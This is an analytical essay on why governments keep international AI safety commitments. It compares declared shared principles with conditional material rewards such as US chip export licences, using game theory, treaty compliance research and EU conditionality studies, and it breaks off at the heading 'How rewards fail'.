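# Shared Principles or Material Rewards: What Makes States Keep International AI Safety Commitments

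## What states are asked to promise, and what counts as keeping it

International AI safety commitments are promises governments make to one another about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build and use powerful AI systems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and list the dangers as fake content, cyber attacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that people can no longer control, though experts disagree about how likely the last of these is. Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few countries have companies that can build such models, but the harm can cross any border, so a government worried about frontier AI has to care about what other governments allow.

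Some AI commitments ask states only to endorse a principle, while others offer a material benefit in return for their promises. A government can sign a summit statement that AI should be safe without accepting inspections or losing anything if it carries on as before. By contrast, in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, offered foreign data centre companies easier access to advanced American AI chips, the processors used to train and run large models, in return for security commitments. Applicants had to say whether they would let US officials check their sites, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted the agency as requiring the company's national government to give Washington its own undertakings. The programme dealt more with the theft and misuse of chips than with the safety of models. It ended in November 2026, according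 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

### What a commitment can require

A substantive safety commitment requires a state to do something specific or make its companies do it. The state might have to ensure that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber attacks, deception or acquiring weapons. It might have to report incidents in which an AI system caused harm or came close. It might have to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Or it might have to limit what developers train or release.

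Most proposals for limits start with the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set their lowest thresholds between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Developers who exceed a threshold might have to undergo audits, hand the work to a joint international laboratory, or stop. Scholefield and colleagues favour a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. Any threshold needs regular revision because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models each year.

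Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result substantially, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A state can therefore keep a promise to test every model and still have a dangerous one within its borders.

Not every state can do all of this. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point to a gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use what others have built, which leaves the main safety decisions to a few governments. The United States and China have legal authority over frontier developers, so they could order tests before release, protect weights where companies create them, and halt a training run. A state that hosts large data centres for foreign firms can do less, but it can guard the buildings, find out who rents large amounts of computing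 power, refuse certain customers and admit inspectors. A state that only uses AI can report incidents and keep unsafe systems out of its own hospitals and ministries. It can also promise never to train a frontier model, though keeping that promise would not require it to change anything it does.

### The two methods defined

A declared shared principle is a value or rule that states jointly endorse in public, with no material reward for keeping it or penalty for breaking it. If a declaration changes what a state does, it does so through socialisation, which means persuasion, social pressure or habit.

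A material inducement is something of economic, technical or security value that one party offers a state on condition that the state does what the party asked. Conditionality is the practice of giving the benefit only after the state has met stated requirements. A shipment of chips to a friendly government with no requirement attached is therefore not a material inducement. The offer must also be credible, meaning the state must believe that it will receive the reward if it complies and won't receive it otherwise.

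Threats are hard to separate from rewards. Someone who refuses to do a thing ends up $100 worse off than if they had complied, whether they were offered $100 for doing it or threatened with losing $100 for not doing it. Some political scientists concluded that promises and threats are the same tactic. Another, David Baldwin, disagreed in his 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, partly because people respond differently to losing what they expect to have than to missing what they never expected. He measured rewards and punishments against a baseline of what the target expected when the influence attempt began. A reward improves on that baseline and a punishment falls short of it, so a $100 bonus is not a reward to a worker who expected $200.

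US chip licences show why this matters. In 2024, a data centre operator in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam already needed American permission to buy advanced chips. *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding, lists both countries as eligible for the programme. The programme gave the operator a more predictable route to permission than it had reason to expect, so the offer was a reward.

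In November 2026, Malaysia was not among the roughly forty countries under the US licence requirement for advanced chips, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then extended the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. If Washington now offered a Malaysian firm a licence in return for its government tightening customer checks, the licence and the chips would be the same as in the Saudi case. But the Malaysian firm had expected to get the chips without a licence, so it would take the offer as a warning that it might lose them.

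Baldwin illustrates this manoeuvre with a man who rocks a boat and then offers to stop if his companion will row, an offer that is attractive only because of the rocking. Baselines also change over time. If Malaysian firms come to take the licence requirement for granted, they would see a later exemption as a reward. Even a rule that never takes effect might change expectations. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. A government that had braced for the rule could count the withdrawal as a gain, although its legal position had not changed. An outsider therefore risks mislabelling an offer without asking how the recipient saw it. Baldwin noted that many Americans thought of their foreign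 aid as a carrot while many recipients saw it differently.

Two other things can be mistaken for inducements or successful principles. The first is help for a state that is willing but unable to act. A government may want to test models but have no staff who know how. Money or training then removes an obstacle without changing what the government wants. A rough test is whether the state would act if acting were free and easy. If it would, the money is help with capacity. If it would still refuse, the money can only work as an inducement. One grant can do both, which makes it hard to measure either effect. The second is coordination that suits everyone. Once most countries report AI incidents in one format, a country that invents its own only makes its reports harder to use. States will keep such an agreement with no reward and very little principle, so their good record is weak evidence for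 either method.

### Signing, complying and having an effect

After signing an agreement, a state complies if it does what it promised, whatever the reason. The promise has an effect only if the state acts differently than it would have without it.

A state can keep a promise without changing anything. Suppose the government of a country with no company anywhere near the frontier promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If nobody has done so ten years later, the country has complied perfectly, but the promise has had no effect. A US promise that leading developers will test their models for some dangerous capabilities would also mostly describe what they do now, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already report running tests of that kind, as Scholefield and colleagues note. The promise might still matter if one of them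 later wanted to stop.

An empty promise lacks depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from the course they would have followed without it. They were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and who blamed most failures on vague texts, limited capacity or social and economic upheaval. Downs and colleagues accepted this finding but doubted the lesson the school drew from it. They pointed out that a school orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before if it has also switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

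The arms control examples from Downs and colleagues support this fairly well. The US–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at the existing level, when the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. The later SALT II treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and signatories cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules often and in secret. The missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they were deep and had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues concede this, but doubt that anyone can say what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties, since the country ceased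 to exist.

A compliance rate can understate or overstate how much states change their behavior. A state that promises to cut something by 40 percent but cuts it by only 30 counts as noncompliant despite changing a good deal, while one that promises no cut and makes none counts as compliant without changing anything.

Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it, and they call both estimates crude. For AI, the two can give very different results. A promise to keep training runs at their current size looks empty when measured against the day of signing, because nobody has to cut anything. But if training runs have been growing every year, the same promise is severe when measured against the trend.

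### When restraint depends on the other side

Depth is hardest to get where states have rival interests, meaning that each state's gain from restraint depends on the restraint of others, and each would gain by defecting or fears that the others will. The temptation to defect and the fear that others will defect are separate problems, and two tables show the difference. In both, states A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. Each cell gives invented payoffs, first A's and then B's.

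**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. If government B shows restraint, government A does better by showing restraint too (3 against 2). If B races, A does better by racing (1 against 0). A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to show restraint. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

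**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races while the other holds back now gets 4 instead of 2, perhaps because it gains a lasting military or commercial lead. The other payoffs are unchanged. Racing is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is exactly 1 more than restraint whatever A believes about B, so trust doesn't help. Both states race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. A will choose restraint only if someone adds more than 1 to its payoff for restraint or takes more than 1 from its payoff for racing.

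Repetition can deter some cheating. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each responds to a breach by racing permanently. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 a year afterwards, instead of the 3 a year it would get by keeping the agreement. Cheating leaves a state worse off if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. But deeper agreements need harsher penalties. In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, both sides start with tariffs of 100 percent. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, while a cut of more than about 37 percent collapses even if the injured side never cooperates again.

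AI could fit either the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) come close to describing the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if the United States accepts limits, rivals will use the time to catch up or pull ahead. They cite the general record of states that cheat when their security is at stake, and reports that rivals have no plans to stop, but they don't test how a rival responds to restraint. Blomquist and colleagues describe a related temptation to enjoy the safety that other countries provide. But a government that thinks an uncontrolled system would hurt it as badly as anyone may well be in the stag hunt. A and B may even be in different games, and outsiders can't easily tell because, as Downs and colleagues remark of states in general, their real preferences are very hard to observe.

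Both problems get worse when regional cooperation is weak, meaning that no regional body can monitor promises, settle disputes or penalise breaches. In the stag hunt, A mainly lacks information. Without a trusted monitor, A has only B's word, and if that leaves *p* below one half, A races. In the prisoner's dilemma, A may know that B is holding back and still gain by racing, so A and B lack a penalty for racing. They also lack a body to settle disputes, so a disagreement over an ambiguous clause can trigger the retaliation they had reserved for actual cheating.

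The European Union shows that a strong regional body can help enforce commitments. Downs and colleagues observe that as its members took on deeper obligations around the time of the Maastricht Treaty, they also strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish defections. This doesn't establish that the Court made the deeper obligations possible, since these states already wanted closer union.

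A region without such a court may still have enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective schemes are often decentralised, with individual states doing the punishing. An outside power can also handle verification, which means checking whether another party has kept its promise, as US officials would do by visiting a data centre in the Gulf. A buyer that wants chips has a reason to allow such visits, but a rival has less reason to let others check its frontier models. That would probably require access to the models themselves, their training data and their code, and McBride and Thierer think it highly unlikely that any competitor would grant it.

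## How declared principles can change what a state does

The best-known argument that states will keep promises without being paid to comes from the managerial school, whose optimism Downs and colleagues doubted. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) makes this argument about treaties, which are legally binding, while declared principles usually aren't. But most of the forces it describes require neither a court nor a payment, so they could also influence a government that has only signed a declaration.

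### The argument, premise by premise

Chayes and Chayes start from the premise that states mostly mean to keep their promises. They admit that nobody can prove this. Anyone who tried to count would have to decide how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the premise because it helps people trying to improve compliance, and they give several reasons to find it plausible.

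A declared commitment can change what a state does partly because officials have little time to rework its costs and benefits, so they follow it unless somebody persuades them to reopen it. A state also settles its position at home before it signs, usually after long argument. Before the 1985 ozone convention in Vienna, the State Department cleared the American position with the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the budget office and several others, so most of the agencies that might have obstructed the agreement had already had their say. Governments also treat an act as worse when it breaks a promise. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with its own system or a similar move, but building one in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have put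 every other kind of cooperation at risk.

If states mean to comply, their breaches need another explanation, and Chayes and Chayes mostly blame unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of the country. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. The United States didn't react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build a later radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Vague wording can therefore cause honest disagreement, but it also lets a state test how far it can go before others object.

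Capacity matters most when a government has to control other people's conduct. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, it has to write rules for power stations and drivers and find the staff and money to enforce them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals, as required. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise. Wealthy governments fall short too. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Promises about frontier AI look more like the sulphur case than the nuclear tests, because companies train most of the models.

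The remaining premise is that a public text helps. Willing officials can see from it what they have to do, and other governments can use it to ask an offender to explain itself. The offender must then defend its reading of the text or change course. But a clearer text can also help a reluctant government find a loophole. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their American sales "voluntarily".

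If the premises hold, compliance can rise without payment. Governments can settle disputes over wording, lend staff or money to states that lack them, and make every state's conduct easier to see. Chayes and Chayes expect imperfect compliance, and compare treaties to a highway speed limit that works well enough even when the average driver exceeds it by ten miles an hour.

The premise about states' intentions is the weakest. Chayes and Chayes concede that some states signed human rights treaties with no serious plan to keep them, and better drafting won't help with such governments. The external incentives model, the main theory of conditional rewards, assumes instead that a government complies when the benefits exceed the costs.

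### Why governments choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), call an agreement hard when it is legally binding, sets out duties precisely and gives another body authority to interpret and apply them. An agreement is softer if it is weaker on any of these counts. The North Atlantic Treaty is binding but very general about what each ally must do for its own defence. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Western and Soviet-bloc governments endorsed human rights, isn't legally binding.

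Governments often prefer soft agreements because such agreements are quicker to negotiate, less restrictive, and easier to revise when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Soft agreements can also lead to stricter ones. European and North American governments agreed in 1979 only to cooperate on air pollution that crosses borders, then accepted limits on sulphur in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988. The same worry about pollution could have produced both the vague agreement and the strict ones, so this sequence doesn't show that one caused the others. Abbott and Snidal see more need for hard law when states could gain a lot by cheating and would hurt others badly by doing so. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma face those conditions, so the theory gives little reason to expect a soft declaration to hold between them.

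### Five ways a text can work

Persuasion changes what officials believe or want. In the 1985 ozone convention, governments promised to do little more than cooperate on research. Scientists then agreed more firmly that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in fridges and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of these gases by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same year. Chayes and Chayes describe negotiation at its best as learning, in which states revise their idea of their own interests. Much of the persuasion came from the evidence about the ozone layer, but the convention kept governments talking as that evidence came in.

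A state can also conform without being convinced. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, in *How to Influence States* (2004), call this acculturation, where a government copies the states around it because it wants to belong or fears seeming backward. After UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, began promoting national science ministries, many countries with hardly any scientists set one up. Governments that copy for this reason may copy only the outward form. For example, they might set up an AI safety institute that has a website but no access to any AI model.

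A state may also keep a commitment because it calculates that breaking it would damage its reputation. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, a state promises not to restrict payments for trade and other current dealings with foreigners. The Fund does not directly reward governments for accepting the article or punish them for refusing. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that governments accept it to convince doubtful investors that they will keep payments free. They would lose that trust if they broke the promise. This loss is close to a material penalty, although no other government has to impose it.

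Domestic groups can cite an international agreement against their own government. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space and claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed it. Congress insisted on the older, stricter reading, and the Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each planned test against it. Opponents of communist governments had less power, but Chayes and Chayes credit human rights agreements, including Helsinki, with helping to inspire the revolutions of the 1980s. However, Stephen Chaudoin warns that groups who would lose from compliance mobilise too, according to *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Criticism from abroad may just make these groups fight harder, so it helps most where a rule's supporters are already nearly strong enough to win.

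Finally, states may need a common rule more than they need any particular one. Pilots who cross borders need the same procedures on both sides, and an international body sets many of those procedures by vote. A country that used different procedures would mostly endanger its own flights. Once everyone knows such a rule, states need little persuasion or pressure to keep following it.

### How a principle spreads

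In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink combine several of these processes into three stages. They define a norm as a standard of proper behaviour for states. In the first stage, campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments one at a time. In the second, the cascade, governments adopt the norm because others have, seeking legitimacy or esteem. In the third, officials have internalised the norm, so they follow it out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

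Campaigners usually need an organisation to work through and enough early supporters to move a norm from persuasion to a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink put the number of supporters needed at roughly a third of all states. It also matters which states support the norm, because some are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. To get from a cascade to habit, governments have to write the norm into law and routine, and professionals such as lawyers, doctors or soldiers have to learn it as part of their job.

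States can adopt a principle quickly. About 60 supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But the United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had kept to the ban for years, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

The critical states would matter even more for frontier AI, because sixty governments with no frontier developer could meet the numerical threshold without affecting a single large training run. A principle about frontier models therefore needs early support from the United States and China.

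### The objection that the promises are shallow

Downs and colleagues object that most agreements are too shallow for a good compliance record to prove much, so they also examined cases where compliance failed. If the managerial school were right, unclear wording and lack of capacity should explain most of these failures. For years, states often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions. Monitoring catches was expensive, but many of the worst offenders were developed countries that had the capacity to do it. Their governments saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries' fishermen would ignore the rules.

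Oil tankers make a better test because managerial scholars presented them as a success story. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so they no longer had to fill dirty cargo tanks with seawater. Compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. The new rule was much easier to check, as the managerial school would recommend. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues conclude that transparency had to be backed by a penalty.

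Chayes and Chayes had already given a partial answer, that a shallow agreement may be the start of a deeper one. Downs and colleagues doubt this even for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. They cite economists who found that the protocol largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they point out that most of the cuts came before ratification. The economists' finding is harder to answer than the timing, which is weaker evidence than it looks because a government that expects to be bound may start cutting early.

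Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. If so, persuasion matters a great deal. But they object that nobody can tell a policymaker how to produce such a change on purpose, while a government can at least design a penalty.

### The objection that only the willing sign

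States that sign an agreement may be the ones that would have done what it requires anyway. Von Stein (2005) tested this on Article VIII of the IMF treaty in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. Simmons had found that states that accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, after controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences. Von Stein thought unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, might explain much of the gap.

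In Simmons's yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, or about 26 percent, against 76 percent for non-signatories. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 percent to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. This is partly because the International Monetary Fund generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

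Von Stein then jointly estimated which states sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories restrict them. The model allows unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with unmeasured causes of restricting. For signatories the estimated correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. For non-signatories the estimate was −0.34, too uncertain to rule out zero. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

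Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that an agreement can attract states that are already willing to comply and still constrain them later. A government may sign in good faith and then face a crisis that tempts it to break its promise. Because its reputation is at stake, it will try harder to keep the promise. A government may also change its policy in preparation for signing, in which case the treaty partly caused the early improvement.

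Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the numbers. Von Stein's method gave an effect of about 13 points for a country one year past its last restriction, where Simmons had found 27. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with the hidden correlations set to zero, the estimate rose only to about 16, so most of the difference came from other modeling choices, especially how each model handled time. They also objected that one of her variables predicted signing too perfectly for the model to give reliable estimates.

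Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries. They looked at six-year periods around each decision to sign and found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. The matched countries had the same average record of restrictions and similar economies, trade policies and political systems. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the true effect could be small. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, though Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture political will by including trade membership and openness to foreign capital.

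Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger theoretical argument, since screening and constraint can clearly occur together. The size of the effect remains uncertain. Even the high estimate comes from a setting that favours reputation, because investors can punish a government by moving their money and no rival gains a military advantage from a breach. Judith Kelley's comparison of the two methods in Central and Eastern Europe is closer to the choice governments face on AI.

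### What survives between rivals

Acculturation works poorly between rivals, who usually care more about their allies' opinions than each other's. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes noted that even the states outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had avoided openly testing nuclear weapons. Five years later India and Pakistan, rivals in a region with no institution able to restrain them, tested within weeks of each other. Almost every other country disapproved, but each government cared more about its neighbour than about that disapproval.

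Domestic groups can hold some governments to their promises more easily than others. Congress could hold the Reagan administration to the ABM Treaty, but no Soviet legislature could have done the same to its own government. The Helsinki Final Act did help opponents of communist governments, but this took more than a decade and concerned human rights, not weapons. A government with strong courts and a free press may therefore be reluctant to make a promise, for fear that only it will have to keep its word.

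Persuasion doesn't require monitoring, but rivals have good reason to doubt each other's arguments, so it works best when each can check the facts for itself. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Both sides could see the benefit of avoiding accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

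Whether the risk of losing trust makes a state show restraint depends on the game. In the stag hunt, A needs to think B is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint. B's promise alone is weak evidence, because B benefits from A's restraint whatever B plans to do. If breaking a public promise carries a penalty of *c* in lost trust, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) − *c* to A, where *p* is the probability that B shows restraint. Restraint is then better when *p* is above (1 − *c*)/2, so a penalty of 0.4 lowers the necessary confidence from 50 percent to 30. B faces the same penalty, so A has more reason to believe B's promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3*p* + 1 − *c* and restraint is worth 3*p*, so a penalty below 1 doesn't make restraint the better choice.

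A breach damages trust only if somebody notices it. The Krasnoyarsk radar was too large to hide, but a secret training run inside an ordinary data centre would be much harder to see. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation and agreed to remove it. The treaty text gave the United States a specific ground for complaint, but Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so the Soviets faced more than embarrassment. The political scientist Dai notes that the expectation of punishment after a dramatic breach helped some US–Soviet agreements even though they had no formal enforcement provisions.

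Agreement on a common rule survives best when neither side gains much by breaking it. The Open Skies Treaty let members, including the United States and Russia, fly unarmed planes over each other's territory with standard sensors. The host country could inspect the plane first or supply its own. Each side did its own checking, so no regional court had to run the system. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

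The best case for declared principles is therefore a rule that protects both rivals and requires little sacrifice from either. If following a rule lowers a state's payoff by only 0.1 in the game above, the threat of losing trust worth slightly more than 0.1 is enough to make the state comply, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Downs and colleagues would call such a promise shallow, and their theory predicts that it needs hardly any enforcement. But shallow promises can be valuable when a small precaution prevents a very large accident.

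In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to decide, so the promise probably changed neither country's plans much. It may have made each side slightly less afraid of the other's plans, although neither can easily check them. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared technical protocols and ways of verifying commitments are promising subjects for rivals to cooperate on in AI safety research. They are more wary of joint work on testing whether models can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because it could reveal national security secrets.

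Rivals may also agree about which outcomes they want to avoid. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Much of its other evidence is draft laws, guidance and company frameworks, so it tells us more about what officials worry about than about what they will do. Neither government gives up much by keeping models from terrorists, because neither wants terrorists to have them. Each would give up far more by keeping a promise to stop training a model that might put it ahead of the other,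 and a public declaration gives neither much reason to do so.

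## How conditional rewards can change what a state does

A material reward can give a state in the prisoner's dilemma the extra payoff it needs to hold back. The best-studied example is the European Union's offer of money, trade and eventually membership to post-communist countries that adopted its rules. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier presented a general theory of such offers, the external incentives model, in *Governance by conditionality* (2004). In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), they assessed how well the model had held up.

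### The external incentives model

In this model, a conditional reward is a bargain. The giver states its conditions and its reward, and the target government accepts if it values the reward more than it minds meeting the conditions. If the target refuses or falls short, the giver usually withholds the reward and does nothing else. The side that needs the deal less, or has better alternatives, gets more of what it wants.

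Clear conditions make compliance more likely, because a government needs to know what earns the reward. Vague demands lead governments to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. If a chip exporter asked a country only to "host chips responsibly", the country might spend a year rewriting its privacy law when the exporter wanted checks on who was renting the machines. The giver can spell out its demands, comment regularly on progress and say which conditions it will never waive. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat clarity as a secondary influence, though. Even a clear demand fails if the reward is too small or the government doesn't expect to receive it.

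The model predicts that money, security or power will achieve more than praise, and large rewards more than small ones. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries around the EU from 1988 to 2004 and found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return for reform.

Rewards also work better when they come quickly, because a government usually bears the burdens of reform now and collects the reward later, perhaps after its leaders have lost office. Delay also gives the giver time to change its mind. A giver that can't deliver the main reward soon can break it into smaller ones, each tied to a particular step.

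The next factor is whether the target believes both the promise of a reward and the threat to withhold it. Making one more believable can make the other less so. If the giver gains little from the deal, its threat to walk away is credible, but the target may fear that it will walk away even after the target complies. If the giver badly wants the deal, as when an exporter's chip companies are desperate for a sale, the target will trust the promise but doubt the threat. As the giver spends money and effort preparing the target during negotiations, its promise becomes easier to believe and its threat becomes harder to believe.

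Governments that offer rewards are more credible when they are consistent. A state has reason to doubt a promise from several governments if any one of them can block the reward for reasons of its own. It also has reason to doubt a threat to withhold the reward if the government making it has already rewarded another country that ignored the same conditions.

The last factor is the burden on the target's government, which depends mostly on domestic politics. Leaders resist conditions that might lose them an election or break up their coalition. They also have to deal with veto players, the people or institutions that can block a change. In a country with frontier AI developers, these might include the armed forces and the developers themselves. Some governments want to comply but lack the staff or money. Others may welcome outside conditions that help them push through a reform they already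 wanted. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier originally assumed that conditions always impose a burden at home, but acknowledged this exception in 2017.

They concluded that credibility mattered most. Governments that believed the offer sometimes made considerable sacrifices at home, while even very large rewards achieved little if governments doubted they would receive them. The 2017 paper reviews other studies, some of them by the same two scholars, so it isn't an independent test. The EU also had an unusually strong bargaining position. It accounted for almost 75 percent of the Western Balkan countries' trade, while they supplied about 1 percent of its imports. A country that needs foreign AI chips may be similarly weak relative to its supplier, but neither the United States nor China is that weak relative to the other.

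### An illustration with numbers

A simple inequality, with invented numbers, shows how these factors combine. Let *R* be the value of the reward to the state and *C* the cost of complying. Let *q* be the chance that the state receives the reward after complying, and *e* the chance that it receives the reward after cheating, which means falsely claiming to comply. Let *V* be the value the state places on the principle itself, including any satisfaction or good reputation it gets from honouring it.

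Complying brings the state *qR* + *V* − *C* on average, and cheating brings *eR*. The state therefore complies if

(*q* − *e*)*R* + *V* > *C*

Suppose the reward is worth 10, complying costs 4 and the state places no value on the principle, so *V* = 0. If *q* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.3, the left side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 4, so the state complies. If *q* drops to 0.5, the left side falls to 2 and the state cheats.

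| Situation | *q* | *e* | *R* | *V* | (*q* − *e*)*R* + *V* | State's choice when *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted giver, fair checks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Complies |
| Doubtful giver | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | Cheats |
| Trusted giver, poor checks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Cheats |
| Principle, no reward | – | – | 0 | 3 | 3 | Breaks its promise |
| Doubtful giver, plus principle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | Complies |

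Without a reward, *R* is zero, so a declared principle is enough only if the state values it more than the cost of keeping it (*V* > *C*). This fits the earlier finding that principles work best between rivals when they require little sacrifice. If the principle is worth 3 and keeping it costs 4, neither the principle nor a reward the state doubts it will receive is enough alone, but the two together can be.

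Poor verification weakens any reward because it raises *e*. A state that can cheat and still receive the reward half the time has much less reason to comply. The giver could compensate with a larger reward, but the size needed grows quickly. With *V* at zero and *C* at 4, the reward has to be worth more than *C*/(*q* − *e*), which is 8 when the gap between *q* and *e* is 0.5 and 20 when the gap is 0.2. If cheating states receive the reward as often as honest ones, no reward is large enough. Poor verification can also lower *q*, since an honest state may be unable to prove that it complied.

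Better inspections can make up for doubt about whether the giver will deliver the reward. With *q* at 0.5, the state gains an average of 1 by complying and 3 by cheating. If inspectors caught all cheating, *e* would fall to zero and the state would gain nothing by cheating, so it would comply.

If the state values the reward 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, a long delay can lead it to cheat. With the trusted giver in the table, it would still comply for a reward two years away, which is worth 8.1 to it today. It would cheat if the wait were three years, because the reward would then be worth 7.3, and half of that is less than 4.

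Real governments don't have one agreed value for *C*. A training limit might be no burden to the finance ministry but a heavy one to the armed forces, and the result would depend on which of them could block the limit.

### How rewards fail

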